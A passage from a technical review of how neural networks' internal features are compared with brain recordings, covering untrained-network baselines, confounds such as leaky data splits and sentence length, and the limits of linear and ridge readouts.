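Researchers can also reverse the usual test by training a network on neural recordings and then asking what tasks its features would support. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues did this in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) with eight "digital twins" of mouse V1, models that imitate the responses of recorded neurons closely enough to replace them in simulated experiments. All eight learned to predict the same recordings from three freely moving mice, and they differed only in the architecture of the part that processes each video frame.

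Lima and colleagues froze the twins and trained linear classifiers on their internal activity to judge the orientation of stripes, detect a faint target and tell which way a cloud of dots was moving. The twins had not been trained on any of these tasks. Classifiers tended to perform better on twins that predicted neural responses better. Across the eight architectures, the correlation was 0.79 for orientation, 0.88 for detecting the faint target and 0.69 for motion, though the last was not quite significant. Performance on motion was close to chance for most twins.

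This complements the results from task-trained networks, but the link may not hold for every task. For example, the networks that Yamins and colleagues selected for predicting IT were worse at recognising objects than those selected for recognition. The correlations of Lima and colleagues are also imprecise because they come from only eight architectures. A generally more capable architecture might also do better on both measures without one causing the other.

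Two of the twins predicted neurons almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533, and were equally good at detecting the faint target. Yet a classifier choosing among eight possible orientations for a pattern was right 78% of the time using the first twin and only 61% of the time using the second. Both twins had learned from the same neurons with the same loss, so training directly on recordings did not make orientation equally accessible in both.

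## How much of the score is due to the task training?

Researchers can find out how much task training contributes to an alignment score by comparing the trained network with an untrained version of it, using the same pictures, recordings and kind of readout.

Untrained networks usually score above zero. Even with random filters, a layer's activations depend on features of the picture, such as where the contrast is. Some activations therefore rise and fall with the responses of neurons, and the readout can give those the largest weights. Suppose a trained network reaches a corrected correlation of 0.50 in IT. If its untrained counterpart reaches 0.10, most of the match depends on training, but if the counterpart reaches 0.45, the architecture and the readout produce nearly the same score without it.

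A trained network could score higher than an untrained one even if its particular task didn't matter, because training also exposes the network to millions of natural images, and many tasks might have taught it similar features. Separating these influences takes several comparisons.

| What researchers vary | What they hold fixed | What a higher score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network is trained | Architecture | This training added something useful for predicting the responses |
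| The task | Architecture and training data | This task added more than the other one |
| The training data | Architecture and task | These data added more than the others |
| The architecture | Task and training data | This architecture gained more, or had more to start with |

### Training and fitting in nine networks

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, separately measured the effects of training and of fitting to brain data. They took nine convolutional networks with 8 to 201 layers, all trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and made an untrained version of each by replacing every layer's weights with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. The brain data were fMRI recordings from the IT of 24 people who saw 62 pictures of faces, objects and places.

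Storrs and colleagues used RSA and added fitting as a separate step. For each layer, they found the 100 directions along which its activations varied most across 3,020 other photographs. Each direction gives a table of dissimilarities between the 62 pictures. The fitting step finds 100 non-negative weights that bring the weighted sum of these tables as close as possible to the dissimilarities in IT. This can correct a layer that has the right features in the wrong proportions. They tested the result on pictures and people they had not used for fitting.

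The table gives the average share of explainable variance for the nine networks.

| | Features not reweighted | Features reweighted to fit IT |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Trained | 0.19 | 0.48 |

(The paper also gives the trained, unfitted value as 0.21 in one place. All four versions also had fitted weights for whole layers, so even the "unfitted" ones used some brain data.)

Training added 0.07 without reweighting and 0.27 with it, so how much training contributes depends on whether the features are reweighted. Storrs and colleagues conclude that learning to classify photographs gives a network features that matter in IT, but not in the proportions found there. On this account, reweighting helps a trained network more than an untrained one because the trained network has more useful features to reweight. A linear readout from units to voxels is more flexible than this reweighting,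 so the exact numbers may not carry over to alignment scores.

Reweighting also shrank the differences between architectures. Before reweighting, 8 of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed by more than the normal variation between people, and afterwards none did. Architectures that did well untrained also tended to do well after training, but reweighting reduced this correlation from 0.49 to 0.07. A fitted readout can therefore hide differences between architectures that an unfitted comparison would show. A larger and more varied set of pictures might still separate the nine networks.

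Comparing layers gives further evidence that training matters. The untrained networks matched IT about equally well at every layer, while the trained networks matched it best about half to three quarters of the way through. Units in deeper layers cover larger parts of the picture whether or not the network has been trained, so this alone cannot explain the peak.

### How far can architecture go?

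The untrained networks in that study were ordinary architectures with their weights scrambled. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner instead looked for untrained architectures that would do well. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they compared dozens of wide, randomly initialised networks with recordings from monkeys and people. Some convolutional networks came close to classic pretrained models. The successful ones reduced the number of positions from layer to layer while greatly increasing the number of filters. In their commentary *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, Wang and Ponce (2025) take the result as evidence that structure alone can help to explain why networks match the brain.

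Some of the benefit of width may come from the readout. A wider layer gives the readout more random features to combine, and a weighted sum of many such features can approximate many different functions of a picture. This can't be the whole explanation, because then any wide network should do well, whereas the result depended on the convolutional design and on how its dimensions changed. Also, the untrained networks came close to classic models, so training may still matter in newer ones.

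A network with random weights can still depend on brain data through its architecture. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search for convolutional architectures that match the brain well. With random weights, the resulting networks outscored pretrained classifiers on both regression and RSA. Because the search used brain data to choose the architectures, this result does not show that a typical untrained network resembles the brain.

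### A disputed case in V1

Training seems to matter least in V1. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports that supervised training improved predictions of V1 neurons only modestly over random weights. Hand-designed filters, tuned to orientation and fineness of detail, did much better than the learned models.

Some studies have even found that untrained networks do better than trained ones. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026), a small network with random weights scored 0.030 higher on RSA with human V1 than the same network trained to recognise objects. Leutenegger's later paper, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), traced most of this advantage to how the fMRI data had been normalised.

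Some voxels respond more strongly than others to every picture, so all the response patterns share a common profile. If researchers leave this profile in the data, two pictures that both activate V1 strongly will have similar patterns even if they look different. RSA then mostly compares how strongly the pictures activate V1. The untrained network's similarities also depended more on overall response strength than the trained network's did, which raised the untrained network's score. When Leutenegger removed the common profile, the untrained network's advantage fell from 0.030 to 0.005.

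Leutenegger then predicted that the same choice would create an advantage in a second dataset, the Natural Scenes Dataset. The trained network scored higher with the dataset's standard normalisation. With the common profile left in, the untrained network scored higher in all eight people, by 0.116 on average.

A linear readout avoids this problem because it fits a separate constant for each voxel, which absorbs the profile. With a ridge readout, the trained network scored higher than the untrained one in both datasets. In the second, when the readout used activations averaged within a 4 × 4 grid, the raw correlation with V1 was 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one. Training improved this network's match to V1, but a readout given only the brightness and local contrast in each grid cell, a much simpler description of the pictures, reached 0.417. The network was small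 and had learned from images only 32 pixels wide, so larger networks may do better.

Trained and untrained networks can also get the same score for different reasons. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* breaks human visual responses into dimensions that are reproducible across repeated viewings, then measures how well a network predicts each one. In some cases, pretrained and random networks had similar overall accuracy but predicted different dimensions well. The difference between their scores would suggest that training had changed very little.

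### Changing the task or the images

To find out which aspects of training help, researchers need to compare trained networks with one another. Conwell and colleagues (2024) used a large collection of networks to compare ones that differed in architecture, objective or training images but were otherwise as similar as possible. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites that study among several showing that training data and objective often matter more than architecture or scale once other factors are controlled.

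Mahner and colleagues used most of the same collection to study what different networks have in common. For each of 162 networks, they reduced the similarities between 22,248 pictures of objects to 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks. The more widely a network's dimensions were shared, the better it predicted recordings from macaque IT (a correlation of 0.74). Untrained networks shared almost no dimensions with trained ones.

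The collection included 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different visual task. Those trained to classify objects or scenes had the largest number of widely shared dimensions, and those trained on tasks such as removing noise from a picture had fewer. This suggests the choice of task affects how well a network predicts IT, but the evidence is indirect because the comparison between tasks measured shared dimensions rather than IT scores.

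Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found a similar link in human fMRI data. The dimensions that best matched the brain were those shared by networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

If learning to classify objects raises a network's score from 0.2 to 0.5, that training added something useful to that architecture, as measured by that readout. Another task might have added as much, because the results above suggest that networks trained in many ways share much of what predicts the brain. So the gain does not show that classifying objects is the only task that would work, or that it is the task that shaped the visual system.

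Comparing networks trained on different tasks can show more specifically how training affects the score. People's visual cortex treats objects that look like animals, such as a mug shaped like a cow, much as it treats real animals, while standard networks do not. In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, researchers fine-tuned networks to treat such objects either as animals or as ordinary objects, then used RSA to compare them with fMRI recordings from 16 people. In the front part of the ventral temporal cortex, the correlation was 0.18 for the animal-biased network, 0.11 for the object-biased network and 0.08 for the standard ImageNet network. Further back, the difference between the two fine-tuned networks was not significant. Knowing that the brain has this bias influenced the researchers' choice of task, but the comparison still shows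 that what a network learns to do with these objects affects its match to the front region.

### Size, amount of training and type of image

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained their own DINOv3 networks so that they could vary one factor at a time. DINOv3 is a family of self-supervised vision transformers that learn to produce consistent features for different views of the same image. They used a ridge readout to compare the networks with fMRI recordings from eight people and MEG recordings from four.

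They also tested whether a network's layers follow the order of processing in the brain. For fMRI, they found the layer that best predicted each region and correlated its position with the region's distance from V1. For MEG, they correlated each layer's position with when it best predicted the brain's response. The table shows how these correlations and the ordinary fMRI alignment score changed during training.

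| Measure | Before training | After training | Training needed to reach half the final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score, averaged over voxels | 0.03 | 0.09 | About 2% |
| Layer order and distance from V1 | Negative | About 0.4 | About 4% |
| Layer order and timing of the response | Negative | 0.96 | About 0.7% |

Measured by raw correlation, an untrained network reached a third of the final alignment score. But in a voxel where the correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.09, the variance explained would rise from 0.09% to 0.81%, so the untrained network would have only a ninth of the final value. The share of the score credited to training therefore depends on the measure used.

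The correspondence between layer order and the order of brain responses is harder to attribute to architecture. Before training, deeper layers tended to match earlier and lower-level brain responses, the reverse of the pattern after training. The layers were already in the same sequence before training, so the sequence alone did not produce the final pattern.

The networks' predictions of V1 and V2 reached half their final accuracy early in training, while their predictions of prefrontal regions took much longer. Across regions, the time to reach half of final accuracy correlated at 0.91 with distance from V1. The networks also matched early MEG responses sooner in training than late ones.

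Raugel and colleagues point out that the regions matched last in training are also those that expand most between infancy and adulthood, have the thickest cortex, respond most slowly and contain the least myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. They suggest that training may reproduce some of the order in which the brain develops. These four properties tend to change together from sensory to higher regions, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence. A simpler possible explanation is that early visual areas respond to simple features that almost any network learns first.

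Larger networks scored slightly higher. Increasing the number of weights from 21 million to 1.1 billion raised the average score from 0.096 to 0.107, with most of the gain in higher regions. Training a network of fixed size had a much larger effect.

To test the role of the images, Raugel and colleagues trained the same architecture separately on 10 million everyday photographs, 10 million satellite images and 10 million microscope images of cells. Training raised the scores in all three cases, so part of the gain does not require scenes that people usually see. But everyday photographs produced the highest scores, in V1 as well as in prefrontal cortex.

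Everyday photographs from the web are still very different from what a child sees. Aw and colleagues trained networks on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. They then compared the networks' peak scores for predicting brain responses with those of the same architectures trained on their standard data. In higher visual areas, the score for V-JEPA2, which learns to predict the features of hidden parts of a video, was 10.4% lower with the children's video. The drop grew from 3.4% in V1 to 16.2% in the highest ventral areas.

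Their own network, the Zero-shot World Model, lost only 1.5% to 2.1% in the same higher areas, depending on its size. It learns to predict a video frame from an earlier frame and a tenth of the frame being predicted. The effect of the training data therefore seems to depend on what the network learns to do with them. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because each network's loss was measured against its score after training on its own standard dataset, and switching to children's video may have been a bigger change for one than for the other.

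These networks also came to match early visual areas before later ones, although their objective and training data differ from DINOv3's. This order is therefore not specific to one training method.

### Stories and code

Models trained on computer code can predict brain responses to English sentences, which might mean that training on any text with abstract structure is enough to make such predictions possible. Parra (*Language, Not Code Abstraction*, 2026) tested this by training the same architecture, GPT-2 small, on five kinds of text: simple English stories, Python programs, C functions, and the same C functions translated into assembly language and machine code.

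The design avoids several problems that affect comparisons of public models. All the models shared an architecture, a training recipe and a tokenizer, which divides text into the pieces a model processes. Parra trained five models on each kind of text, 25 in total, from different random seeds to compare the effect of the text with the ordinary variation between training runs. Parra also chose the main score, the average over all 12 layers, in advance, which rules out picking a favourable layer after seeing the results. Three models with random weights served as a baseline.

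The table gives average raw correlations for four sets of recordings.

| Recordings | Random weights | Code | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading 243 sentences | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| fMRI, reading 1,000 sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| fMRI, listening to stories | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface, reading sentences | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Models trained on stories scored clearly higher than those trained on code in the first two sets, but not in the other two. Code models scored about the same as random ones in all four sets, so we can infer little from their positive scores about what they learned from code. Training on more abstract programming languages didn't consistently produce higher scores either.

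In the first two sets, every model trained on stories also beat every random model, but the differences were not statistically significant after Parra corrected for twelve comparisons, because there were only three random models. More random models would have been easy to add, since they need no training.

The amount of training was less well controlled. The models went through the Python files nearly seven times, the stories a little more than once, and only about a third of the assembly code. Many of the Python files were duplicates. Parra's results are therefore better evidence about these particular training runs than for the general claim that code cannot teach a model anything relevant to the brain's response to language.

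To find out what the models had learned from the stories, Parra also trained new models on versions in which an invented word replaced each noun, verb or other content word. These models predicted responses to ordinary English sentences about as well as models trained on the original stories (0.115 and 0.107), so familiarity with the words was not necessary. Shuffling the words within sentences made no detectable difference either. With three models per condition, the tests could have missed small effects, and it remains unclear which property of the stories produced the gain.

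## Can confounds in the stimuli produce the score?

Even when training raises a network's score, part of that score may come from a confound in the stimuli. For example, if long sentences evoke more brain activity than short ones, a network that represents sentence length will predict part of the response without representing what the sentences mean. Researchers have examined this problem most closely in language, including in two reanalyses of one influential study.

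### Forty-three language models

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with three sets of recordings from the brain's language network, a group of frontal and temporal regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonsense words. The simplest models were static word embeddings, which represent a word by the same list of numbers wherever it appears. Most of the others were transformers, which represent a word differently depending on the words around it.

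| Dataset | People | Material | One row of the brain's table | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 (fMRI) | 10 | 168 short passages, read sentence by sentence | One sentence (627 in two experiments) | 0.32 |
| Fedorenko2016 (electrodes on the brain's surface) | 5 | 52 separate sentences, read word by word | One word (416) | 0.17 |
| Blank2014 (fMRI) | 5 | 8 spoken stories of about five minutes | One two-second scan (1,317) | 0.20 |

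They fitted each readout on 80% of the stimuli, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this five times with different test stimuli. GPT2-XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion weights trained to predict the next word, did best overall. Its score was close to 100% of the noise ceiling on Pereira2018 and Fedorenko2016, and 32% on Blank2014.

These percentages are relative to low ceilings. The ceiling for Pereira2018 is a correlation of 0.32, which corresponds to about 10% of the variance in the recordings. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated the ceilings by predicting one person's recordings from other people's and extrapolating to infinitely many people. Maier and colleagues suspect that this procedure makes ceilings too low.

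Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the brain better, with a correlation of 0.44 averaged over the datasets. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with how well models predicted the brain. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the human language system is optimised for prediction.

They also found that untrained models did surprisingly well. GPT2-XL with random weights still averaged about 51% of the ceiling, which suggested that the transformer architecture alone might make a model brain-like. As a check, they gave each word a random list of numbers as long as GPT2-XL's representation, and this scored below 15% on average. Size alone therefore didn't explain the result. But the random lists contained no information about a word's context or position, so the check could not rule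 out that this information produced the untrained network's score.

### How a shuffled split leaks

Schrimpf and colleagues divided the stimuli into fitting and test sets without keeping neighbours together. In Pereira2018, some sentences of a passage could be in the fitting set while others from the same passage were in the test set. This can raise the score in three steps:

1. Brain responses recorded close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Blood flow changes slowly, for instance, and so does a reader's alertness.
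2. Language models also tend to represent neighbouring sentences similarly, because the sentences share a topic and the model receives the earlier ones as context.
3. The readout can therefore learn how active a voxel was during a particular passage and apply this to the passage's test sentences.

Suppose a voxel ignores language and its activity just drifts over time. A person reads two passages, A and B, of four sentences each. The "model" has four features: "early in A", "late in A", "early in B" and "late in B". "Early in A" is 1 for the first two sentences of A and 0 for all others, and the other features work the same way. The model encodes only roughly when each sentence is read and nothing about its words.

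| Sentence | Recorded response | Prediction, shuffled split | Prediction, whole passage held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | used for fitting | 6.5 |
| A2 | 3 | 2 | 6.5 |
| A3 | 5 | used for fitting | 6.5 |
| A4 | 4 | 5 | 6.5 |
| B1 | 7 | used for fitting | 3.5 |
| B2 | 6 | 7 | 3.5 |
| B3 | 6 | used for fitting | 3.5 |
| B4 | 7 | 6 | 3.5 |

In the shuffled split, the fitting set contains the first and third sentences of each passage. Each feature is on for exactly one of these sentences, so a ridge readout with a tiny penalty predicts that every test sentence will evoke the same response as its neighbour. The squared errors add up to 4. Always predicting 5, the average response in the fitting set, would give a total of 10, so the strict R² is 1 − 4/10 = 0.60.

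If we now hold out all of passage A, its two features are 0 for every sentence in the fitting set, so the penalty keeps their weights at zero. The readout then predicts passage B's average, 6.5, for every sentence in A. The same happens when we hold out B. The readout does exactly as well as always predicting the average, so R² is 0.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) tested a finer version of this time code on the real data. This version gives similar values to stimuli that are close together within a passage, sentence or story, and unrelated values to stimuli from different ones. With shuffled splits, it predicted the brain data about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three datasets. When whole passages, sentences or stories were held out (a grouped split), the time code scored zero, as it must. GPT2-XL's score also fell,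 but stayed significantly above zero.

Some of what the time code predicts may still be a response to language, because sentences in the same passage share a topic. But a shuffled split cannot separate that response from drift.

The leak also changes which layers look best. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, an earlier paper by Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues on the same datasets, found that GPT2-XL's early and late layers predicted Pereira2018 best with shuffled splits, while its middle layers did best with grouped ones. Across layers, the shuffled and grouped scores correlated at −0.93 in one of the dataset's experiments and −0.76 in the other. If the leak raised every score equally, comparisons between layers and models would still hold.

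### Length, position and word meaning

Grouped splits do not remove every confound. If the first sentence of every passage evokes a strong response, a feature that marks first sentences can predict responses even to passages not used to fit the readout. Besides using grouped splits, both reanalyses therefore measured how much of GPT2-XL's score such simple features could reproduce.

They calculated this by fitting readouts with and without GPT2-XL. Suppose GPT2-XL alone explains 4% of the variance, the simple features alone explain 3.5%, and the two together explain 4.5%. GPT2-XL then adds one percentage point to what the simple features explain. That is 25% of the 4% it explains alone, so the simple features account for the other 75%.

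For the Pereira2018 dataset, Feghhi and colleagues added sets of features in order of complexity. The table shows the share of trained GPT2-XL's explained variance that each set accounted for.

| Features | Experiment with 384 sentences | Experiment with 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| The above and static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
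| The above and word senses (a computer mouse or an animal) | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| The above and sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The trained GPT2-XL explained little beyond what the other features already did. Adding it to them raised R² from 0.0354 to 0.0388 in the larger experiment and from 0.0576 to 0.0579 in the smaller one. These values are not corrected for noise, but the improvement is small even relative to the R² of GPT2-XL alone, which was 0.0315 in the larger experiment and 0.0371 in the smaller one.

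Sentence length and position accounted for 98.4% of the untrained GPT2-XL's explained variance in one experiment and all of it in the other. Feghhi and colleagues also worked out how a network with random weights represents these properties. The network adds a fixed vector for each position in the text, so sentences at the same place in different passages get similar representations. The nonlinear function in its first layer makes the average activation positive, so summing over the words of a sentence gives a larger total for a longer sentence.

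Hadidi and colleagues extended the analysis to all three datasets, using position and word rate (the number of words in each sentence or scan). When analysing the trained model on Pereira2018, they also used GloVe, a standard set of static word embeddings.

| Dataset | Trained GPT2-XL, shuffled split: share from the time code | Untrained GPT2-XL, grouped split: share from position and word rate | Trained GPT2-XL, grouped split: share from simple features |
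|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | Over 80% | Over 98% | Over 85% (with GloVe) |
| Fedorenko2016 | Over 50% | Over 98% | Over 80% |
| Blank2014 | Nearly 100% | Over 98% | Nearly 100% |

The result for Blank2014 means little, because GPT2-XL explained almost none of the variance there, and any share of such a small amount is unstable. In the other two datasets, adding GPT2-XL to the simple features significantly improved predictions for about 3.4% of voxels and 4.7% of electrodes.

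The untrained models' scores were the main evidence that the transformer architecture is brain-like without training. Counts of words and sentences score as well, which is a strong reason to doubt that evidence.

The case against the trained model is weaker, because much of what the features accounted for in Pereira2018 came from static word embeddings. Word meaning is part of language, and the embeddings also learned it from text. The results therefore leave little evidence that GPT2-XL combines words in context as the brain does, but GPT2-XL and the brain may still share information about what individual words mean.

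Even that is hard to establish with Pereira2018, because position and word rate accounted for about 55% of the variance that GloVe explained. When two sets of features predict the same variance, the analysis cannot show which set the brain responds to. In Fedorenko2016, activity at many electrodes rises over the course of a sentence, perhaps because the reader is building up its meaning. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that position may be a proxy for a real linguistic process there.

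### Which findings survive?

Hadidi and colleagues tested the link between next-word prediction and readout score in these datasets, using 36 of the original models and the original measurements of how well each predicted the next word. With grouped splits and the best way of extracting each model's activations, the link was significant only when they included static word embeddings, which do poorly on both measures. It was not significant among models that represent words in context.

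The apparent advantage of models that read only from left to right, such as GPT2-XL, also depended on how each sentence was represented. Schrimpf and colleagues used a model's activations at the last token, which in Pereira2018 is always the full stop. Even with grouped splits, this choice gave left-to-right transformers a significant advantage in 51.1% of comparisons with transformers that read in both directions. The figure fell below 10% when Hadidi and colleagues averaged or summed the activations over the whole sentence. Models that use context still predicted brain activity better than static word embeddings in all three datasets, as Schrimpf and colleagues had reported.

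Other studies may need rechecking. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) reported that training language models to follow instructions raised their alignment scores by 6.2% on average, and that alignment scores correlated at 0.81 with performance on a test of world knowledge. Hadidi and colleagues list this paper among eight studies that used shuffled splits, only one of which clearly reported doing so. Two of the three datasets in the instruction-tuning study were Pereira2018 and Blank2014, and the gain on the third was smaller, at 3.8%.

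But Hadidi and colleagues found shuffled splits in only one of 28 language studies that used other recordings. The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, who has worked on several of the studies with grouped splits, assessed a preprint of their paper in *Open reviews* (2025). He agreed with its criticism of shuffled splits but worried that readers would apply it to research that had avoided them. He pointed out that Caucheteux and King had found the link with next-word prediction in much larger samples, with fMRI recordings from 100 people and MEG recordings from 95. Antonello and Huth had found it in a few people who each listened to five hours of stories.

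Nastase also suspects that the three datasets suit simple features unusually well. They are small, and two of them use short, isolated texts that may not engage readers much. The method for locating the language network favours voxels that respond strongly to all sentences, but a readout needs voxels whose responses differ between sentences. The published version of the reanalysis accepts much of this, limiting its conclusions to the three datasets and describing the evidence elsewhere for the next-word link as mixed but leaning positive.

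A link that holds under grouped splits still needs an explanation. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that transformers predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But the models' word surprisal did not follow the same pattern across layers as the alignment scores. The paper argues that the scores may mainly reflect word meanings represented in both models and brains. This explanation fits the results for Pereira2018.

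Natural text can also produce misleading scores when the splits are sound, because neighbouring words carry information about each other. Some researchers have used a model's representation of a word to predict brain activity from before the person heard it, and concluded that the brain had anticipated the word. The activity could instead be a response to earlier words that are correlated with it. In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026) reanalysed MEG and electrode recordings and concluded that these early signals do not show anticipation, though eLife's editors called the evidence incomplete.

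*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied a strict set of tests, L-PACT, to three other datasets. In all 146 final comparisons, controls such as random or time-shifted features could explain the apparent match. The analysis reused derived data, and few recordings had everything needed for all the tests, so it is weak evidence about language models in general. In a follow-up, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), Jia kept blocks of data together and controlled for timing, simple features and the size of the representation. On two of the same datasets, 67 of 432 comparisons passed a test of prediction alone, so some predictive power survives strict controls in a minority of cases.

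### Backgrounds in pictures

Pictures have confounds too. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, tested one in a set of macaque IT recordings that Brain-Score uses. The monkeys had seen objects on randomly chosen backgrounds, and the dataset included pictures of the same object in the same pose on different backgrounds, so the researchers could run a controlled experiment without new recordings.

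Malhotra and Bowers fitted the usual readout and tested it on 168 pairs of pictures. In the control condition, the network received the same picture that the monkey had seen. In the swap condition, it received the same object in the same pose on a different background. The swap reduced the variance explained by more than half in all four networks they tested. It should have made little difference if the score depended only on the object.

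The backgrounds were random, so if IT did not respond to them, replacing one with another should not have lowered the score on average. The drop therefore suggests that IT responds to backgrounds and that the networks' features predict this part of its response. This is a confound if the score is treated as a measure of object recognition, as Brain-Score's users often do, but it is not evidence that the networks fail to match IT. The remaining score may not come from object recognition either, because the two pictures in a pair also share the object's texture.

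### What to look for in a paper

A reader can check most of these problems from a paper's methods section.

- The test set should contain whole passages, stories or scanning runs, and the paper should say so. A model's context should not run across the boundary between fitting and test data, and researchers should calculate any normalisation from the fitting data alone.
- The paper should report how well simple features predict the same responses, and how much the network adds to them. For language, these include word rate, sentence length and position, and for speech also loudness and individual sounds. For pictures, they include local contrast and background.
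- The simple features need their own ridge penalty in a joint readout. A single penalty for a handful of simple features and thousands of activations can stop the readout from using the simple ones, which makes the network's contribution look larger.
- An untrained network should go through the same splits and the same comparison with simple features.
- Conclusions about which model or layer is best should hold for more than one way of extracting activations.
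- Raw scores should appear next to noise-corrected ones, with the number of voxels where the readout did worse than predicting the average. Setting negative values to zero can hide a readout that fails in much of the brain.
- A claim about a particular property, such as object shape or grammar, needs a controlled experiment.
- The strongest tests use material that differs more from the fitting set, such as words that never appeared in it, or recordings from new people.

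## What can a linear readout not tell apart?

Well-designed data splits and controls can show that a network's score does not come from a confound. Even then, networks with quite different representations can get the same score, because a linear readout can recombine some of a network's features and give the rest no weight.

### Networks that mix the same features

Suppose *M* is the table of a layer's activations, with one row per picture and one column per unit. A readout with weights *w* predicts the responses *Mw*, ignoring the constant term. In a second network, each unit computes a weighted sum of the first network's units, so its table is *M*′ = *MA*, where *A* contains the mixing weights. Suppose also that *A* is invertible, meaning that another mixing, *A*⁻¹, undoes it.

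The second network can then make any prediction that the first one can, by using the weights *w*′ = *A*⁻¹*w*:

*M*′*w*′ = *MAA*⁻¹*w* = *Mw*

Likewise, the first network can produce any prediction that the second can, with the weights *w* = *Aw*′. Ordinary regression chooses the weights whose predictions come closest to the recorded responses, so it makes the same predictions from both networks, for new pictures as well as old ones, and the two alignment scores are identical.

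This argument holds only if there are enough pictures to determine the weights. With fewer pictures than units, many sets of weights can fit perfectly, and the result depends on which one the software returns. Programs often return the smallest weights that fit, which works like ridge regression with a tiny penalty.

### Why ridge regression favours strong features

The ridge penalty can give the two networks different scores if one needs larger weights than the other to make the same prediction. Rotating the features doesn't change the scores, because the sum of squared weights stays the same. Amplifying every unit by the same factor has the same effect as changing α, so cross-validation can correct for it.

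When features are uncorrelated and average zero, ridge regression multiplies each feature's contribution to the prediction by *S* / (*S* + α), where *S* is the sum of the feature's squared activations over the fitting pictures. Weak features therefore lose most of their contribution, while strong ones keep nearly all of it. When features are correlated, the same rule applies to the layer's principal directions.

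For example, suppose a site's response is *x* + *y*, where *x* and *y* are uncorrelated and each has a sum of squares of 100. One layer has units that compute *x* and *y*. Another has the same units, but the second is ten times weaker. With α = 100, the results are:

| Units in the layer | Prediction | Correlation with the response |
|---|---|---|
| *x* and *y* | 0.50*x* + 0.50*y* | 1.00 |
| *x* and *y*/10 | 0.50*x* + 0.01*y* | 0.72 |

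Ordinary regression would predict the response perfectly from either layer. A smaller α would improve the prediction from the second layer, but it usually also fits more noise.

A ridge score therefore depends partly on how strongly a network represents each feature, and networks often don't represent their most important features most strongly. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes small networks trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about 32 binary inputs. The easy question was whether one particular input was on, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly, and a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations could give either answer. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one for only about 5%. This is partly because networks learn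 easy features first. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap.

The same problem can arise in the brain recordings. If a feature accounts for 5% of their variance, missing it lowers a network's score by at most 5 percentage points of explained variance, however much the animal's behaviour depends on it. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that very different architectures may get similar scores on brain data partly because networks learn simple features whatever their objective.

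Some evidence suggests that weak dimensions matter in the brain. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, found that responses to natural scenes vary along a very large number of dimensions. The variance falls from one dimension to the next following a power law, but people still share many of the weak dimensions. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, by contrast, only three dimensions carried 88.6% of the weight in a measure of which response patterns recur when people see the same pictures again. That analysis covered 515 pictures and early to intermediate visual areas, and it gave most weight to the dimensions that recurred most reliably. The two findings could both be true if the weak dimensions are real but hard to detect with so few pictures. A network could then get a high score by matching only the few strongest dimensions.

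### Features that the brain lacks

The invariance above applies to two networks with the same features. A network can also have many features that the brain lacks and still score just as well, because the readout only predicts brain activity from the network's features, not the reverse.

Suppose a "brain" has two neurons whose responses are *x* and *y*. Model A has two units, *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Model B has 100 units. One computes *x*, one computes *y*, and the other 98 respond to things unrelated to either.

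| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Readout for the first neuron | ½(*x* + *y*) + ½(*x* − *y*) | 1 × *x*, and 0 × everything else |
| Readout for the second neuron | ½(*x* + *y*) − ½(*x* − *y*) | 1 × *y*, and 0 × everything else |
| Variance in the neurons that the model can explain | 100% | 100% |
| Average variance in the model's units that the neurons can explain | 100% | 2% |

Both models can get a perfect alignment score when their units are used to predict the two neurons. Model B fails only when the neurons are used to predict its units, because they predict two of the units perfectly and the other 98 not at all.

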